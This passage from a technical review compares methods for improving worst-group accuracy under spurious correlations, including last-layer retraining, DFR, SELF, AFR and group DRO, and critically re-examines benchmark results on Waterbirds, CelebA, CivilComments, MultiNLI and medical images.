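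The reported gain of "up to 17%" matches the rise from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, though the second table puts that gain at more than 20 points. The gain on CelebA is about 7 or 8 points in both tables. On Waterbirds, one table shows a gain of 5 points and the other shows none. Neither figure is reliable, because 5% of the training set contains only about three waterbirds on land. Retraining on data already used to train the network made little difference on any dataset, which is consistent with the earlier results on memorized training data.

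Worst-group accuracy fell on MultiNLI. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar suggest that the network needed the 5% of training data that was held out. Another of their experiments counts against this, because worst-group accuracy was still only 64.7% when they trained the network on the full training set and retrained its last layer on separate validation data. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class-balanced retraining has no benefit there to offset fitting the last layer on less data.

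### Selecting examples by disagreement

Class balancing left a large gap to DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI. To narrow it, the same study introduced selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which picks a small number of held-out examples likely to come from rare groups. The version that did best overall compares two stages of one training run:

1. Train a network with ERM and save a copy from an early point in training.
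2. Run both networks on the held-out examples and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Select the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest differences and obtain class labels for them.
4. Continue training the existing last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced.

A simple model shows why disagreement should single out minority examples. Suppose a network's score is α × core + β × spurious, and the later network has moved an amount Δ of weight from one feature to the other. The two scores then differ by

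Δ × |core − spurious|

If both features are +1, as in a majority group, the two networks' scores are the same. If one feature is +1 and the other is −1, the scores differ by 2Δ, whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. Just Train Twice, by contrast, requires the early-stopped network to be more biased, which it was not on CivilComments.

The next table compares ways of fitting the last layer on half of the validation set. All the SELF versions also used the other half, with its attribute labels, to choose the number of examples, the learning rate and other settings.

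| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out examples, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, examples with the highest ERM loss | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| SELF, examples with the most disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| All held-out examples, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

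Selecting examples by disagreement comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset. But on CelebA, selecting them at random already provides 6.5 of the 10.2 points that SELF gains over class-balanced retraining. Random selection does not target blond men, but like the other versions, it adjusts the existing last layer instead of training a new one, and its settings are chosen using data with attribute labels. These two features probably account for much of SELF's advantage on CelebA, although the random version's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

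The makeup of the selected examples also predicts accuracy poorly. On CelebA, only 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement were blond men. On CivilComments, about half of the examples chosen for high loss came from the worst group, yet selecting by high loss scored almost 18 points below random selection. Even after training on those examples, the last layer misclassified more than 99% of them. They were apparently too hard to fit without changing the features, and some may have been mislabeled.

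### Weighting examples by the network's own errors

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, kept all the held-out examples and gave more weight to those that the network predicts badly. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set until it fits the data.
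2. For each example i in the other 20%, record p̂ᵢ, the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
3. Compute a fixed weight for each of these examples.
4. Retrain the last layer on the weighted loss, with a penalty for moving far from the old last layer.

The weight in step 3 is

weightᵢ = βᵢ × exp(−γ × p̂ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ βⱼ × exp(−γ × p̂ⱼ)

where βᵢ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class of example i. The constant γ is zero or positive and sets how strongly the weights favor badly predicted examples. The sum runs over all held-out examples, so the weights add up to one.

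Suppose the held-out set has three images: a landbird on land, a waterbird on water, and a waterbird on land. The network classifies the first two correctly but misclassifies the third as a landbird. The set has one landbird and two waterbirds, so β is 1 for the landbird and ½ for each waterbird.

| Held-out image | p̂ | β | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 1 | Weight at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
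| Landbird on land | 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 37% | 6% |
| Waterbird on water | 0.90 | ½ | 25% | 20% | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | ½ | 25% | 43% | 90% |

At γ = 0 the weights balance only the classes. As γ grows, the misclassified image comes to have most of the weight, and the new last layer depends on fewer examples. The effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is a standard measure of this. In this example it falls from 2.7 images at γ = 0 to 1.2 at γ = 4.

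In a real dataset the badly predicted images are rare, so a large weight on each of them can give the groups roughly equal total weight. In both Waterbirds classes, the majority group is about 19 times as large as the minority group. Two weights within a class can differ by a factor of at most exp(γ), so equalizing the groups requires exp(γ) ≥ 19, or γ of at least 2.9. The necessary value is higher still because the network predicts some minority images well. Qiu and colleagues found that at γ = 4.4, each of the four groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

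No value of γ balances the groups on CelebA. Blond women are the group with the second-lowest accuracy, and there are over 16 times as many of them as blond men. Any γ large enough to help blond men gives far too much weight to blond women, which lowers accuracy on people who are not blond. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to turn the predicted probabilities and the class label into weights that balance the groups. It failed on CelebA, which suggests that the predictions don't contain the necessary information. Equal group weights, set using attribute labels for the same held-out photographs, gave about 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

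On the other datasets, AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments. It beat Just Train Twice by 3.7 points on Waterbirds and was within a point of it on the other three datasets. AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average, while Just Train Twice took about three times as long. On MultiNLI, the search covered values of γ between 100 and 100,000. At such values, only examples that the network misclassifies with near certainty have noticeable weight, so AFR resembles SELF with high-loss examples more than it resembles a balancing method.

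AFR still uses attribute labels to choose γ, the penalty and the stopping point. Without this tuning, one fixed setting with γ = 4 gave 84.4% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA, well above ERM but far below the tuned results. AFR needs few labels for tuning. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation labels, or about five images, AFR kept most of its gain, while DFR overfitted and fell below ERM. With plenty of labels, DFR did better than AFR on CelebA.

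### Neural collapse as a possible explanation

None of this explained why a held-out set with the same imbalance should help. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, a phenomenon in which long training shrinks the features of each class toward their average. Their hypothesis had three parts:

1. During ERM training the features of each class collapse to the class average, which the majority group dominates, so the last layer learns a biased boundary.
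2. The network has not trained on the held-out examples, so their features do not collapse and still show how the groups differ.
3. Gradient descent on these features moves the new last layer toward the maximum-margin classifier, which in some settings is also the best one for the worst group.

To test the first part, they measured how widely the features spread within classes compared with the distance between classes:

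NC₁ = (1/K) × trace(Σ_within × Σ_between⁺)

Here K is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_between is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. The expression is zero when collapse is complete, and with a single feature it equals the variance within classes divided by K times the variance between them.

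Computing NC₁ directly for a ResNet-50 would have required about 150 gigabytes of memory, because each matrix has over 100,000 rows and columns. Hill and colleagues instead estimated it using random vectors z, which took 2.3 megabytes. The average of z · Mz over many vectors approximates the trace of the matrix M, and Mz can be computed without storing M.

NC₁ dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. However, NC₁ seems to have been measured on the values before the network averages over image positions, since the ResNet-50's 100,352 features equal 2,048 channels times 7 × 7 positions. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could collapse further than the full set. Still, the results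 show no sign of the strong collapse that the hypothesis needs.

The evidence did not support the third part either. After ten times the usual number of training steps, the retrained last layers were still some distance from the maximum-margin direction. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds, between 0.46 and 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only three runs, but the slow convergence alone rules out an explanation that depends on reaching the maximum margin.

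### Varying the group ratio in both stages

Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group in the same class, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0. They controlled the ratio separately in the ERM training data and the held-out data for the last layer, so they could train a network on very unequal groups and retrain its last layer on equal ones, or the reverse. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the ERM networks whose last layer was not retrained.

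Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had the higher group ratio. It gave no significant improvement when the ratios were equal, and it made results worse when the held-out data had the lower ratio. A last layer fitted at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, especially on CivilComments. The pattern was the same with a small Swin Transformer on the two image datasets.

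As a summary, they calculated how closely the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining rise and fall together, with one correlation for each held-out ratio:

| Dataset | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
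| MultiNLI | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Each correlation covers only five ratios, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. All the values for Waterbirds and CivilComments do, but only one for CelebA and none for MultiNLI. CelebA's low value of 0.35 may be noise, since the test set has just 180 blond men and each setting had three runs. The correlations also don't identify which stage's ratio is responsible. The direct comparison of ERM and retraining at equal and unequal ratios is better evidence for the claim.

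The design also limits each run to at most four times the size of the smallest group, because the total must stay constant up to a ratio of 1.0. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images for both stages together, and at a ratio of 0.05 only about ten of them belong to minority groups. The experiment isolates the effect of group balance well, but on this dataset it uses far less data than a developer would have.

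### Where the earlier gains came from

On the unmodified benchmarks, retraining the last layer without balancing, on held-out data with the same group proportions, also either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. The earlier results from 2023 were similar, except on Waterbirds. When LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar retrained an ERM network on half of the validation set without balancing, worst-group accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 45.4% on CelebA and fell from 63.8% to 54.7% on CivilComments. It rose from 72.4% to 87.5% on Waterbirds, the only dataset whose validation set has balanced backgrounds.

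Class-balanced retraining reached 92.6% on Waterbirds because balancing the classes of the validation set also balances its groups. Retraining on data held out from the training set gave little or no gain.

On CelebA and CivilComments, class-balanced last-layer retraining improved on a weak baseline, because long training with class upsampling had already lowered the network's worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer reversed this loss. This is consistent with the results that LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar list for comparison, in which class upsampling with early stopping reaches 76.8% on CelebA and 78.9% on CivilComments, about the same as their retrained networks. However, early stopping needed attribute labels to choose the stopping point, while class-balanced retraining did not. Retraining is therefore still useful for a developer without such labels, even though it does not outperform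 a well-trained network.

Hill and colleagues found a few cases that balance did not fully explain. On CelebA and CivilComments, three combinations of balancing methods for the two stages beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. They tried 16 combinations on each dataset, so a few leads of this size could easily arise by chance.

The same explanation applies to AFR. At γ = 0, AFR is class-balanced retraining with upweighting. A higher γ shifts weight toward the rare groups, as long as they are the ones the network predicts badly. AFR's results on Waterbirds and CelebA support this. The groups became nearly equal on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, where accuracy stayed below DFR's.

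Hill and colleagues count SELF among the methods that balance groups implicitly, but it fits that description less well. Only 2% of the examples it chose by disagreement on CelebA were blond men, and only 4% of those on MultiNLI came from the two rarest groups, which would make up 33% if the groups were equal. SELF still gained 10 points over class-balanced retraining on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. Group balance can explain little of these gains. Tuning with attribute labels may explain part of them, as the result for random examples suggests.

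Hill and colleagues also argue that DFR is probably the upper limit for last-layer methods that lack attribute labels. AFR stayed below DFR's published scores on all four datasets. SELF came close to DFR or slightly exceeded it. Its clearest lead was on MultiNLI, where the version that uses an early-stopped network's errors reached 73.3%, compared with DFR's 70.8% in the same study. But that study tuned SELF and ran DFR with fixed settings.

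### Whether equal groups are the best target

DFR is an upper limit only if equal groups are the best data for training a last layer, which is not the case for MultiNLI. In the group-ratio experiment, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues say this is because the best balance for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share, which agrees with the earlier evidence that one of its largest groups is also one of the hardest.

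The method of Qiao and colleagues searches for the best weights directly. It estimates how a slightly larger weight on example i would change the loss of group g:

influence = −∇L_g · H⁻¹∇lossᵢ

The gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss, which describes its curvature. A negative influence means that more weight on the example would lower the group's loss. H is small enough to invert for a last layer, though it would be far too large for a whole network. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters guarantees a single best solution.

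This method's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over the four datasets, one point above DFR. It led DFR by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments, the two text datasets. The methods tied at 92.9% on Waterbirds, and DFR led by 1.3 points on CelebA. Equal groups therefore seem to be a good target on the image datasets and a poor one on MultiNLI. However, this method's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 79.8%, compared with 82.1% for DFR.

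For Waterbirds, Qiao and colleagues fitted the last layer on 479 training images, which would include only about six waterbirds on land. The information about rare groups came mostly from the labelled validation images that guided the weights. Guiding the weights this way can also overfit, so they kept a separate half of the validation set for choosing the final model.

When data is limited, the minority can also need more than an equal share of the weight. In the earlier example, where the minority class has 20% of the data, Stromberg and colleagues' formula for equalizing class errors gives that class 64% of the total weight instead of 50%. The group adjustment in the original group DRO experiments uses a similar idea.

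To apply the formula to real networks, Stromberg and colleagues had to decide how many features to count, because most features in a trained network carry almost no information of their own. In their CelebA experiment on straight hair, three directions captured 99% of the variation, so they counted three features. Straight hair appears in 21% of the photographs. With 20 examples for retraining, the formula gives a weight of 5.3, compared with 3.8 from the class sizes, and the larger weight led to a much lower error on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are almost identical, although neither was quite the best in the experiment. The formula assumes squared loss and two classes with equally spread features, and the tests covered only classes, so it is still unclear how well the formula applies to groups.

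How a method balances groups matters less than some results suggest, because much of the difference seems to come from how the last layer is trained. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues found a wide gap between DFR and group upsampling, but they trained the upsampled layer only briefly. Hill and colleagues also found subsampling clearly better, with 20 epochs and no regularization. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar trained for 100 epochs with mild regularization and got 87.0% with group upsampling and 88.1% with group subsampling.

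### Errors in the labels

Wrong attribute labels do more harm when group sizes are very unequal. If 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be labelled "water", as many as the landbirds on water that were labelled correctly. Balancing by these labels would raise the true share of water backgrounds among landbirds to only about 25%, instead of 50%. The same error rate would do little damage in the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. AFR and SELF avoid the problem when fitting the last layer because they use attribute labels only for tuning. Qiao and colleagues tested errors in the class labels instead. They flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out training data, and worst-group accuracy declined only slightly because their method gave almost no weight to mislabelled minority examples. They did not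 change the validation labels that guided the weights, so the test does not show how errors in the attribute labels would affect the method.

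## Independent re-runs and harder data

Scores for the same baseline on the same dataset differ by as much as 36 points between papers, which makes any method's reported gain hard to interpret. Two papers that propose new methods provide further scores. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints results from the 2023 benchmark of Yang and colleagues. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists ERM and group DRO next to its own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and group DRO's gain over ERM in points.

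| Source of the scores | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | Gain | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019, tuned | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 41.1 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 7.2 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 91.4 | 16.5 | 46.9 | 88.9 | 42.0 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, group DRO stopped early | 68.9 | 90.7 | 21.8 | 44.0 | 90.6 | 46.6 |
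| Yang and colleagues, reprinted by Park and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 26.4 |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6 | 90.6 | 28.0 | 47.7 | 89.3 | 41.6 |

On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy stays between 86.9% and 90.6%, while ERM's ranges from 44.0% to 79.7%. Group DRO's gain over ERM varies from 7 to 47 points, almost entirely because ERM's accuracy varies. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of both methods varies.

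### What tuning and stopping do to the gain

Much of the spread comes from how researchers choose the final model. Idrissi and colleagues selected their ERM models by worst-group validation accuracy, which gained 15.6 points over selecting by average accuracy, while Kirichenko and colleagues used no early stopping. But a little tuning does not guarantee a strong baseline. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM's weight decay and stopping time and still got only 47.8% on CelebA.

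The stopping rule matters just as much for group DRO. The group DRO networks of Izmailov and colleagues scored 68.5% on Waterbirds at the end of training, so without early stopping their 21.8-point gain would have been a 0.4-point loss.

These choices can change both the size of a gain and the ranking of methods. DFR's 88.3% on CelebA is 41.4 points above the ERM result in the paper that introduced DFR, but only 8.6 points above the ERM result from Idrissi and colleagues. Group subsampling's 89.1% on Waterbirds is higher than two of the six group DRO scores in the table and lower than the other four.

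The six rows are also not all independent measurements. Kirichenko and colleagues took their group DRO scores from the 2019 experiments. In the main comparison by Jo and colleagues, the scores for AFR and for DFR refitted on training data match the published ones to the decimal on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so they may have been copied rather than measured again. In their separate label-noise experiment, AFR scored 88.3% on clean Waterbirds data, compared with the published 90.4%.

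### The 2023 benchmark

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. The results that Park and colleagues reprint from Yang and colleagues include a third image dataset, MetaShift, and a form of upsampling called resampling. Worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 82.6 ± 0.4 |
| Resampling | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
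| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| LISA | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 84.1 ± 0.4 |

Resampling came within 1.6 points of group DRO on all three datasets and achieved at least 90% of group DRO's gain over ERM. This result, obtained with a weaker ERM baseline, supports the 2021 finding that simple balancing achieves most of that gain.

Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is the lowest score in the first table by more than eight points. LISA, which trains on blends of examples from different groups, scored ten points higher in the same benchmark, so a better score was possible with the same data and network. Group DRO depends heavily on regularization, and its low score may be due to a different range of settings in the search.

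The ranking also depends on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on balanced data helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attributes absent from training.

### Eight training images per rare group

The standard benchmarks have at least 56 training examples in every group, and most have over a thousand. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR and group DRO on far less data. They drew on five image collections:

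- Squares consists of synthetic images of a small red square. The class is the brightness of the square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling uses CelebA faces with an added watermark, which is usually bolder on people who smile.
- Blond uses CelebA hair color, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The two hospitals that supplied them produce images with different color casts.
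- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of maturity. Mature follicles tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion.

The first four each come in two versions, one with a single rare group and one with two. Every version has 800 training and 200 validation images, and each rare group makes up 1% of the data, or eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,205 training images, with at least 93 in every group.

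For each of these nine training sets, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 with ERM, without pretraining, and then tried to correct it with each method. For DFR, they fine-tuned the existing last layer on a group-balanced subset of the training data (372 images for Follicles, 32 for each of the others). For group DRO, they kept training all layers on the whole training set, with a weight decay of 0.1. The table shows accuracy in percent, and "Average" is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies.

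| Training set | ERM, worst group in training | ERM, worst group in test | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 100 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, one rare group | 100 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 12.5 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
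| Blond, two rare groups | 100 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Blond, one rare group | 100 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 100 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 100 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 49.4 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine training sets, with a mean of 48.4% against 35.8%. Delzer and Bender selected models by average group accuracy, which was higher for group DRO on only five sets, with a mean of 71.3% against 68.8%. They conclude that group DRO is generally preferable to DFR in this setting.

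Group DRO took much longer to train than DFR. It often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand, while DFR typically converged within a few. There were so few images that even the longest run took less than two hours.

### Whether scarce minority data explains the result

Both methods had the same eight images from each rare group, so scarcity limits both. Neither raised worst-group accuracy on Blond by more than 2.4 points. Scarcity limits DFR more, because balancing the groups leaves it with only 32 of the 800 images.

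Memorization explains the difference between the methods better. On most of the training sets, the ERM network already classified every training image correctly, so the loss on DFR's 32 images was close to zero and the last layer had almost nothing to correct. Delzer and Bender offer this explanation and name Follicles as the one exception, but by their own training accuracies, Smiling with two rare groups is another. There the network classified only one of the eight images in its worst group correctly. These two training sets are the only ones where the network had not memorized its rare groups, and the only ones where DFR beat group DRO on the worst group. Smiling has just eight images per rare group, so DFR can help with that few if the network has not yet fitted them.

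The pattern comes from one run per training set, and the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, with around a dozen in the smallest group. But it agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier finding that DFR falls behind group DRO when DFR reuses the training data. This happened on CelebA with 1,387 blond men in the training set, so DFR can fall behind even when the smallest group is not extremely small.

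Delzer and Bender held out no data so that every method would start from the same network and images. They acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. Their version of DFR also keeps the old last layer and omits the L1 penalty and the averaging. Their group DRO also differs from the usual form because it starts from an already biased network. The study is therefore good evidence about repairing a trained network without new data, but weaker evidence about DFR with a held-out set.

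### Choosing a model with two validation images

With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image shifts the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model with 80% accuracy on the rare group classifies both images correctly only 64% of the time, while a model with 40% accuracy still does so 16% of the time. A search over many poor models will therefore probably find a few that score 100% on those two images.

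Delzer and Bender found this to be a smaller problem for DFR and group DRO than for methods with more settings to tune, but the scores are still erratic. In a second round, they replaced the true attribute labels with labels inferred by clustering heatmaps, which show the parts of each image that influenced the network's prediction. On Smiling, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, while DFR's fell from 34.1% to 18.8%. On Camelyon17 with one rare group, group DRO fell from 75.6% to 38.6%. Group DRO's 36-point gain on Smiling with worse labels suggests that chance played a large part in which model was selected.

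The standard benchmarks hide this difficulty, which Sagawa and colleagues had foreseen in 2019, because their validation sets contain far more minority examples.

### Skin lesions and colored patches

Medical images test whether DFR works on a spurious feature that nobody designed. Le and colleagues used 20,394 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, in which the classifier must tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then applied DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50 after ERM training and ran everything five times. Accuracy, in percent:

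| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group on which ERM did worst. DFR's lowest accuracy is 77.7%, on benign lesions without a patch. Under the usual definition, which takes each method's lowest group accuracy, the gain is 13.3 points instead of 21.5.

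The ERM scores also suggest that patches were not the main problem. If the network treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant lesion should have lowered accuracy, but malignant lesions with and without patches scored almost the same. Malignant lesions make up only 12% of the training images, so class imbalance could explain much of ERM's weakness on them. Balancing the classes alone might then have achieved part of DFR's gain, but Le and colleagues did not test this or run group DRO.

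After DFR, accuracy in both classes is much higher on images with a patch than on those without, possibly because the pasted patches look different from the real ones. All the patches on malignant images are pasted and all those on benign images are real, so a last layer fitted on these images could learn to use the difference to predict the class. Repairing the dataset would then have added a new spurious feature.

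For more direct evidence, Le and colleagues examined the network's weights and features. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Whole-image heatmaps also showed that DFR shifted attention toward the lesion but sometimes still responded to the patch.

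This evidence consists of selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such heatmaps may be inaccurate. A mixed feature with a large weight also doesn't prove that the prediction depends on the patch, because other features can cancel its influence.

### How entangled features limit a new last layer

Researchers call a feature entangled when it carries both core and spurious information. Suppose the bird b and the background s each take the value +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and that a network has the feature

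h = b + 0.8 × s + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the majority groups, b and s agree and h is 1.8 away from zero on average. In the minority groups they disagree, and h is only 0.2 away from zero on the correct side. If h is the only feature, a last layer can make it larger or smaller, but this does not change the ratio of bird to background.

Now give the network a second feature with independent noise of the same size. The results depend on what the second feature contains:

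| Features available | Score that the last layer can compute | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h only | h | 99.98% | 65.5% |
| h and a pure background feature, s + noise | h − 0.8 × second feature | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| h and an opposite mixture, b − 0.8 × s + noise | h + second feature | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Entanglement is therefore harmful only when no other feature can cancel the spurious part. In the second row, the last layer can cancel it only by subtracting the pure background feature. A nonzero weight on such a feature can be part of the correction, so the weights of single features are hard to interpret. DFR's L1 penalty may even hinder this correction, because it discourages weights on features that are useful only for cancelling others.

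### Average pooling as a source of entanglement

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured entanglement by changing one part of an image at a time. They used MNIST-CIFAR Dominoes, with the digit as the spurious part and the photographed object as the core. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the digit. Their measure is

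core share = change from replacing the core ÷ (change from replacing the core + change from replacing the spurious part)

averaged over many images. It is 100% if only the object matters and 0% if only the digit does.

| Network | Core share of the prediction |
|---|---|
| ERM, trained on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with one additional layer before the last | 83.0% |
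| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |

DFR removed a little less than half of the digit's excess influence. This result is better evidence than heatmaps that a retrained last layer can still depend on the spurious feature, because it measures the effect on the prediction.

Chew and Wang trace the problem to global average pooling. Many convolutional networks use this step to reduce each feature map, a grid of responses over image positions, to a single average. Most of their feature maps responded to both the object and the digit, but at different positions. Averaging over positions mixes the two before the last layer can treat them separately. They replace the average with an attention module, which gives each position a weight that depends on the image, and retrain this module together with the last layer on a small balanced set. The core share then rises to 95.2%.

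Dominoes is a favorable case for this method because the two parts of each image never overlap. On colored digits, where color and shape occupy the same positions, the method did about as well as DFR. The diagnosis is therefore convincing for spurious features that occupy a different part of the image from the core feature, such as backgrounds, patches and watermarks.

The baselines in the same paper are also useful because Chew and Wang added DFR's balanced set to the other methods' training data, which removes the advantage in labelled data that DFR has on the standard benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights three times for each method. The scores are accuracies in percent on the groups where the correlation fails, not on the single worst group, which probably explains the high figure for ERM on CelebA.

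| Dataset | ERM | Group subsampling | Group reweighting | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 59.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 87.1 |
| Average | 71.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.7 |

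With equal access to labelled data and no pretraining, group DRO beats DFR on four of the six datasets, but its average lead is only half a point. The clearest differences are on Waterbirds, where DFR loses its earlier lead and trails by 3.4 points, and on UrbanCars, where DFR leads by 4.9. The simple methods as a whole remain competitive, with both balancing methods within two points of group DRO on average.

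Chew and Wang also found that DFR improved on Spuco-Animals when they trained the feature extractor with spectral decoupling, a penalty meant to stop a network from relying on the features that are easiest to learn. Evidently, ordinary ERM training had not produced the best features for last-layer retraining on this dataset.

### Whitening the features

A last layer can also favor the spurious feature because of how widely that feature varies. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study this effect in linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted on the features of a network. Their argument has four steps:

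1. Describe the features by uncorrelated directions, where direction k has variance λₖ.
2. Let vₖ be the weight on direction k after rescaling that direction to a variance of one. This weight measures the direction's influence on the prediction.
3. The usual penalty on the squared size of the weights then equals a constant times Σ vₖ² ÷ λₖ, so influence is cheaper through directions that vary more.
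4. The maximum-margin classifier minimizes the same sum and therefore has the same preference.

Suppose the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1. The penalty for one unit of influence is then 0.04 through the background and 1 through the bird, which favors the background by a factor of 25. Whitening, which requires no attribute labels, makes the penalties equal by rescaling all the uncorrelated directions to a variance of 1.

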